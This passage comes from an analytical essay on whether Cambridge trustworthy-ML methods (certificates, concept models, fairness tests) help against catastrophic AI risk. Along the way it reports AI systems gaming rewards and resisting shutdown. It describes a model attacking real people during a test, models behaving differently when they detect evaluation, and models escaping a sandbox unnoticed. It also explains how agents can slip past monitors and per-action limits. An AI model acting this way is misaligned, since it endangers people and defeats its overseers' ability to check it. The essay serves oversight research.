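People could also lose power collectively. Organisations might each hand a little more decision-making to AI systems to save money, until nobody could easily take it back or understand the overall plan. Power might instead pass to the few people who build and own the systems.

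Finally, some harms remain unidentified. Chan and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a system that was trained to score points in a boat-racing game and drove in circles without ever finishing the course. They also discuss goals that help with almost any other goal, such as getting money or avoiding shutdown. They cite an experiment in which more training by reward made a language model express such goals more often, but warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

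Chan and colleagues address the objection that calling software an agent excuses the people who made it. They reply that agency and responsibility are separate, and that employers can be liable for harm done by staff they hired carelessly. To the objection that progress towards agents might be slow, they reply with a modest forecast that scaling up existing methods would produce appreciably more agentic systems. The forecast was right, and by June 2026 *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) was examining how developers supervise the software agents they work with.

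The proposed remedies are less developed. They include simulations before release, better documentation, limits on computing power, and a ban on systems above some threshold of agency in areas such as energy, finance and criminal justice. A threshold would need a single scale, which the paper's four marks of agency don't provide. A trading program may act directly on the market but plan only seconds ahead, while another system may plan years ahead but only give advice. Chan and colleagues call for ways to measure agency but don't say how to rank those two. The paper contains no experiment.

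The paper has 22 authors, 14 of them at Cambridge. Krueger, Alan Chan and Tegan Maharaj set its direction, and Chan and Maharaj were also among its eleven main writers. Weller, Bhatt and Katie Collins, then a student, took part from the trustworthy machine learning group, but none of them is credited with a major contribution to the writing or direction. The paper draws on their field, and cites Zilka's work on criminal justice for an example of harm from automated decisions. It is best read as an attempt by alignment researchers to address the fairness community, with support from some of its members.

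The funding was also mostly separate. Weller acknowledged his Turing AI Fellowship and the Leverhulme Trust, while Chan had money from Open Philanthropy and another author from Longview Philanthropy. The government funded Weller's fellowship, and so helped to pay for research on loss of control. Funding for the 2021 paper was divided in the same way.

The 2026 study of software agents cites the paper, so researchers who study human oversight know of it, but the citation alone doesn't show that they used the four marks.

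### Counting the publications

Weller's public list of papers, dated July 2026, gives a rough idea of how much of his work concerns very capable systems. A reasonable rule is to count a paper only if its main subject is harm from AI that is among the most capable available or acts largely by itself. This excludes papers that merely use a language model or study robustness or interpretability in general. Most papers have to be judged by title. *Frontier AI Auditing* is undated but is included as recent because it comes first among the preprints.

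| Type of entry, 2023 onwards | Total | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 10 | 0 |
| Conference papers | 66 | 1 |
| Workshop papers | 17 | 0 |
| Preprints | 1 | 1 |
| All | 94 | 2 |

The agency paper and *Frontier AI Auditing* are the two entries that connect with catastrophic-risk research, about 2% of the 94. Three of the 94 are workshop versions of papers also listed under conferences, and leaving them out barely changes the percentage. Searching for "alignment" would mislead, because the 2025 article *Getting aligned on representational alignment* is about how similarly people and machines represent the world.

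The count depends somewhat on which papers qualify. Including the 2025 paper on tamper-resistant unlearning, which Weller wrote with Krueger and others, would bring it to three. One could also argue for including two more, one on how language models interact in networks and one on training them to estimate their own uncertainty, which would bring it to five.

The list on Weller's own page also omits *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence credits him with co-authoring. Four of his co-authors on the *Science* paper also worked on it, as did Diane Coyle, with whom he had written about explanation. Adding this paper to the most generous count gives six out of 95, or about 6%.

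These percentages are low partly because so much of the list is general machine learning. A fairer comparison is with Weller's other work on trustworthy machine learning, which since 2023 includes six co-written conference papers on certificates and cryptographic proofs alone. The count also gives a paper with 22 authors the same weight as one with three, and it leaves out anything that Bhatt, Zilka, Jamnik or van der Schaar wrote without him. It doesn't measure whether the group's other methods are useful against catastrophic risk. But the agency paper, the auditing preprint and the paper on computing power all have first authors from outside the group, so Weller's work on this subject has mostly been on other people's projects.

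## Whether the methods carry over to catastrophic risk

Joint workshops and papers show that Weller and some alignment researchers took an interest in each other's problems, but not that a certificate, a concept-based model or a fairness test would help against an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe. There are reasonable arguments both that these methods would help and that they wouldn't.

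The argument that the Cambridge work fed into research on catastrophic risk has three premises:

1. Dangerous AI systems need the same properties as a trustworthy loan or bail model.
2. Methods developed on small models extend to large general ones.
3. Alignment researchers have adopted the methods.

So does the argument that the work stayed apart:

1. The Cambridge group mostly studies single decisions, and alignment researchers study agents that pursue goals.
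2. The failures the group studies come from flawed data, whereas a dangerous system might mislead the people examining it.
3. The two fields have different readers, funders and institutions.

Both arguments could be partly right. A method might be useful against catastrophic risk even if no alignment researcher has used it, and researchers in two fields can have separate funders and still read each other's papers.

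### Shared properties

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophers' worries about existential risk into a technical agenda. The 2016 paper set out five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervising systems whose work people can't fully check, exploring safely, and staying reliable when conditions change. Jacob Steinhardt, one of its authors, organised two workshops with Weller that year.

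Wicker, Piratla and Weller bounded a model's unfairness across populations that differed from the training data, which is very close to the problem of keeping a model reliable when conditions change. On explainability, Roytburg and Miller pair the transparency that ethics researchers want with the interpretability that safety researchers want, since both groups face models that nobody can follow. However, the two groups want explanations for different people. Someone refused a loan needs grounds for an appeal, while an alignment researcher is more like the developer or the expert auditor in Weller's list of eight purposes.

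Fairness methods carry over least to catastrophic risk. An AI system that shut down a power grid would be just as dangerous if it harmed men and women equally. The 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop grouped fairness with reward hacking, but the two don't share a method. An inspector can check for fairness by comparing acceptance rates between two groups of applicants, while reward hacking has no similar comparison.

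A system can have these properties and still be unsafe. Robustness keeps a system's behaviour steady despite disturbances, so if an agent has a goal its developers didn't intend, robustness helps it pursue that goal.

### Large general models

Certificates are the hardest of the Cambridge methods to extend. The largest networks in the work on stable explanations had about half a million parameters, and language models have billions. Interval bounds also get looser as they pass through the layers of a network. If each layer widened the range by an extra factor of 1.5, the range would be about 58 times too wide after 10 layers and more than 600 million times too wide after 50. Training for certification can reduce this factor, but in a deep network it would have to stay very close to 1.

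The other difficulty, which faster computers wouldn't solve, is defining what counts as a small change. For a scan, it might be a slight difference in brightness. For text, putting "don't" in front of "delete the files" is a tiny edit that should completely change what an agent does, while a total rewording might call for exactly the same action. Someone would have to define which instructions should get the same response, and for a general-purpose assistant that is close to defining what every instruction means.

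Concept-based models have a similar problem, because a general model deals with far more than the ten signs of arthritis on a knee x-ray. Jamnik's group has reduced the number of labels people must supply, but its method still starts from a broad list.

Methods that need only a model's outputs carry over more easily. Prediction sets require scores and a collection of cases with known answers, whatever the size of the model. "Algorithmic resignation", Bhatt and Sargeant's proposal that software should withdraw in certain cases, could become a rule that an agent must ask a person before making any payment it is unsure about. The guarantee behind a prediction set is weaker for agents, however, because it assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, and an agent changes its own circumstances as it works.

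The premise therefore holds for some of the group's simpler methods, but not yet for the mathematical guarantees, which alignment researchers would have most reason to want.

### Citations and borrowing

The third premise, adoption, is a historical claim that could in principle be tested against citations. There are few relevant examples, and they are rather mixed.

The clearest borrowing in concept-based models was by Cambridge researchers, when Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik adopted sparse autoencoders from mechanistic interpretability. Citations of concept bottlenecks don't necessarily show Cambridge's influence either, because researchers elsewhere had revived the idea. The same is true of citations of certificate methods, since Weller's co-authors applied interval bounds and zero-knowledge proofs to new questions but invented neither.

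Unlearning methods are more likely to carry over. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a measure for language models similar to the one in the 2025 paper by Weller, Krueger and others, though mainly to warn that it can mislead.

The 2026 study of human oversight does cite the agency paper, but alignment researchers led that paper, so the citation mostly reflects their influence. The 58 references in Roytburg and Miller's own study include reviews of mechanistic interpretability and work on controlling untrustworthy AI, but none is by Weller, Bhatt, Zilka or Jamnik. This is only a small piece of further evidence, because it comes from a single reference list and the study is about co-authorship.

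The claim that alignment researchers adopted the group's methods is unproven without a count of the papers that use them. A test would collect the alignment papers from 2025 and 2026 that cite, for example, concept embeddings or *Confidential-PROFITT*, and separate those that use the method from those that only list it as related work. The test would also need to check what the Cambridge papers cite.

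### The loan model and the agent

A bank might have a loan model that treats similar applicants alike and doesn't change its decision or explanation when an application changes slightly. Independent auditors have certified these properties. The bank then puts an AI agent in charge of its lending business. The loan model's certificates are still valid, but they don't cover the agent, which can email applicants, move money and write software.

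The reason is partly mathematical. A certificate for the loan model guarantees something about the output $f(x')$ for every application $x'$ close to $x$. An agent takes an action $a_t$ in a situation $x_t$, and that action helps to produce the next situation:

$$x_{t+1} = g(x_t, a_t).$$

Here $g$ stands for everything outside the agent that responds to it, including customers and other software. Guaranteeing the agent's behaviour over a month would require bounding every situation it could bring about, but nobody has a formula for $g$.

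Checking each action separately isn't enough either. An agent that needs permission for payments above £1,000 can still move £90,000 without it by making a hundred payments of £900. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring AI systems, distinguishes between mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The Cambridge methods mostly deal with mistakes, but the harm in this example comes from the strategy, since no single payment is a mistake or breaks the rule.

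A model may take an action that it would call harmful if asked. During a test of hacking ability at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they rely on. The targets were real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then re-created the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

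Mythos 5 would have scored well on those cases as a classifier of harmful actions, and it failed only when it had to act. This strongly supports the premise that studying decisions is different from studying agents.

The systems people use to monitor AI agents, however, do make single decisions. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and block the dangerous ones. That monitor is in effect a classifier with the categories "allow" and "block", so the questions Cambridge researchers ask about classifiers all apply to it. These include whether rewording an action gets it past the monitor, whether the monitor is right as often as its confidence implies, and whether a human reviewer takes notice of its warnings. Bhatt and Weller have studied the last question directly, with discouraging results when the advice was bad.

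This is probably the most promising way to carry the work over, but monitoring an agent is harder than assessing loan applications. A misbehaving agent might search for the one wording that will fool the monitor, which most loan applicants don't do. Good average performance on ordinary cases would then be worth little. The monitor is also likely to be a large language model itself, which brings back the problem of scale.

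The group has also done some work on agents. Weller's proposal for "police" agents was an early version of the same idea. But that proposal and the agency paper are exceptions, and most of the group's work is about predictions.

### A model that behaves differently under test

The classifier mistook snow for wolves because of its training photographs, and it made the same error whether or not anyone was testing it. In much of its work, the group assumes failures of this kind, which an examiner will find given enough suitable test cases.

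The group has also studied deception, so not all the failures it studies come from data. *Confidential Guardian* and *Confidential-PROFITT* both guard against dishonest companies, using cryptography to tie a company to one model. But a company could be honest and still have a model that behaves well only when the input looks like a test. A zero-knowledge proof could then correctly show that customers are using exactly the model that passed the audit, and they would still be at risk.

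Recent results make this less hypothetical. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that in one test before release, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether somebody was evaluating it. A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily act on it, but the report also says AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when monitored. It adds that in OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

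AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those attempts exclude the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

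A simple calculation shows what test recognition would do to an audit. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of cases when it takes them to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a share $s$ of the test cases, the auditor will measure

$$r_{\text{test}} = (1 - s)\,r.$$

With $r = 5\%$ and $s = 96\%$, the auditor sees misbehaviour in 0.2% of cases. If the model never treats ordinary use as a test, the true rate there is 5%, which is 25 times higher. Running more tests would only make the estimate of 0.2% more precise. The sampling formula that Wicker, Piratla and Weller used for their fairness bounds has the same limit, because it accounts for chance in drawing the sample but not for a model that behaves differently when tested. The values of $r$ and $s$ are invented, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way in general.

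One answer is to make tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The models couldn't reliably tell the simulation from real use. This is encouraging, but examiners may have to rebuild such tests whenever models improve.

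Another approach is to treat good and bad results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets might be simulated, and its justifications were invalid. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is much weaker evidence of alignment.

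A third answer is to look inside the model, and Cambridge research on concept bottlenecks is relevant here. Margeloiu and colleagues detected leakage in these bottlenecks when a model performed better than its named concept could explain. The same reasoning applies to the working that language models write out before they answer. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. If a model can do that much without writing anything down, its written reasoning may omit much of its actual calculation.

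Weller's requirement that a faithful explanation hide nothing important is at least as relevant to frontier models as to loan models. The Cambridge researchers have a clear account of how explanations fail and some experiments that detect these failures in small networks. They don't have a method that would reveal whether a frontier model behaves differently when it is being watched.

### Who works with whom

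Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, covering machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. A paper with only safety keywords counted as safety, one with only ethics keywords as ethics, and one with both as mixed. They classified each author by adding up that author's papers.

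| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,442 papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| The 4,564 authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

Their main result is that 83.1% of co-author links stay within one field. If the single-field authors in the table had paired up at random, the figure would be about 50%.

The divide may be less deep than it looks, because half the authors in the table are mixed and it isn't clear how the study counted them. The study also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. So for every 100 links between the fields, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 links out of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the headline figure without a third category. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left the mixed authors out of this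 calculation or assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the headline figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields.

Their other measurements suggest a smaller gap. A chain of five co-authorship links connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration is not specific to safety and ethics.

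For the Cambridge group, the study's topic labels matter more than its percentages. It classes robustness as safety, and fairness and transparency as ethics. A researcher with one paper on certified robustness and another on fair lending would count as mixed without ever having worked on catastrophic risk. For this reason alone, Weller's group would probably appear to connect the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller also describe two complaints that keep the fields apart. Ethics researchers object that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers object that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. The second complaint hardly applies to Weller's group, which has spent years turning fairness into formulas, though these sometimes omit parts of what fairness means.

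The institutional divide is therefore real, though less complete than the headline suggests, and the mostly separate funding of Weller's joint papers fits this pattern. The divide is still the weakest of the three premises for separation, because co-authorship shows only who works together, and the study acknowledges that ideas can pass between people who have never met.

### Views at Cambridge on existential risk

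Weller supports work on both kinds of harm. He says on the Future of Life Institute's website, in answer to why he cares about AI existential safety, that he is "passionate" about trying to make the development and deployment of AI safe and ethical. As an example of his related research, he listed the institute's workshops he had attended, the workshops he had organised, and his papers on trustworthy machine learning.

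He evidently regards those papers as relevant to existential safety, but the statement doesn't explain how they would reduce the risk. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone define the field as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity comparable to or greater than extinction. A certificate for a loan model would be hard to fit under that definition, though the paper on checking developers' claims fits more easily.

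Lawrence is far more sceptical. In 2016 he published a response to *Superintelligence*, the book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine better than people at everything might pursue some fixed goal at humanity's expense. One of Lawrence's objections was that errors build up quickly when anybody forecasts a complicated world, so there must be a limit to how far ahead even a very intelligent machine can see. A machine that understood this would often hold off acting, whereas Bostrom's imaginary machine goes on making paperclips after the first million because it can never be completely certain that it has made enough.

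Lawrence also thought the fixed goal contradicted the premise. People juggle many goals, some of them conflicting, and adjust them as circumstances change. A machine that couldn't do this would be worse than people at something important, so it wouldn't be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

This last objection is mostly about what the word means. A machine could be poor at weighing goals and still good enough at hacking to do enormous damage. The point about holding off is more interesting because it concerns how a sensible machine ought to behave, but the AISI incident suggests that real machines may not behave that way. Mythos 5 had poor grounds for thinking its targets were simulated, and it attacked them anyway.

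Another of Lawrence's arguments has held up better. He argued that people who prepare for a distant technology will probably prepare for the wrong version of it. His example was Jules Verne, who correctly foresaw a journey to the moon but expected travellers to be fired there from an enormous gun. Lawrence didn't oppose all regulation. He worried about machines that use huge quantities of personal data to predict what people will do, which doesn't require superintelligence, and he thought talk of doomsday distracted from that danger.

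He seems not to have changed his mind much. According to The Critic's *An intelligent book on AI?* (2024), he argues in *The Atomic Human* that AI will "probably not" wipe everyone out, and that the real threat comes from people putting too much faith in complex, fallible systems. Bhatt and Weller study the same problem of misplaced trust. In *AGI*, Koetsier interviewed him about what he considers misconceptions about artificial general intelligence, the idea of a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. His research group, ML@CL, concentrates its policy work on data governance and public benefit.

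Other Cambridge researchers have argued that separating near-term from long-term concerns about AI is a mistake. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) wrote in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that people worried about the distant future should care about today's issues, because the policies, research directions and collaborations that develop now could shape that future. In return, people working on today's issues could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on the long term. This is a sensible case for cooperation, and it doesn't require any technical method to carry over. For instance, a regulator that had learned to audit lenders would have staff and legal powers that might later be useful for auditing AI companies.

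In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl, then at Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argued that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions, each with a range of answers.

| Question | An unfair loan model | A model that behaves differently under test |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: how advanced is the AI? | Not very | Among the most advanced available |
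| Impacts: when do the effects occur? | Now, though lost opportunities can last for generations | Now in tests, perhaps later on a large scale |
| Certainty: how well do people understand the problem? | Fairly well | Documented in tests, with wider consequences uncertain |
| Extremity: how large could the harm be? | Serious for the people refused | Possibly catastrophic |

In 2020 most people would have called the second case long-term. It now concerns systems that exist, so the answers to Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions about capabilities and certainty have changed, while the possible harm is as extreme as before. Researchers can describe that change with the four questions but not with the labels "near-term" and "long-term".

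Prunkl and Whittlestone also gave an example of the confusion that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its arriving soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore asked researchers to say exactly what they mean by the labels, to state the assumptions behind their priorities, and to find out why other people's differ.

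Clearer language won't remove the technical differences, so a researcher who answers all four questions carefully still can't certify an agent with methods designed for a loan model. The proposals also may not be widely known, since Roytburg and Miller, who want the same reconciliation, cite neither.

Another Cambridge article, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, recommends studying what current research might lead to in the next five to fifteen years. It relies on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody can predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time they are obvious it is often too late to change them. Looking that far ahead might avoid both problems. Chan, Weller and their co-authors took roughly this approach in their paper on agency.

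*Bridging the gap* more modestly proposes borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. A fairness researcher and an alignment researcher could both support outside audits of AI companies, one to detect discrimination and the other dangerous behaviour. TIME reports that Whittlestone sees oversight, accountability and closer scrutiny of technology companies as solutions to both sets of problems, but accepts that there are sometimes trade-offs. The trade-offs are likely to be greatest in research funding, because a grant for fairness certificates doesn't also pay for work on models that can detect when they are being tested.
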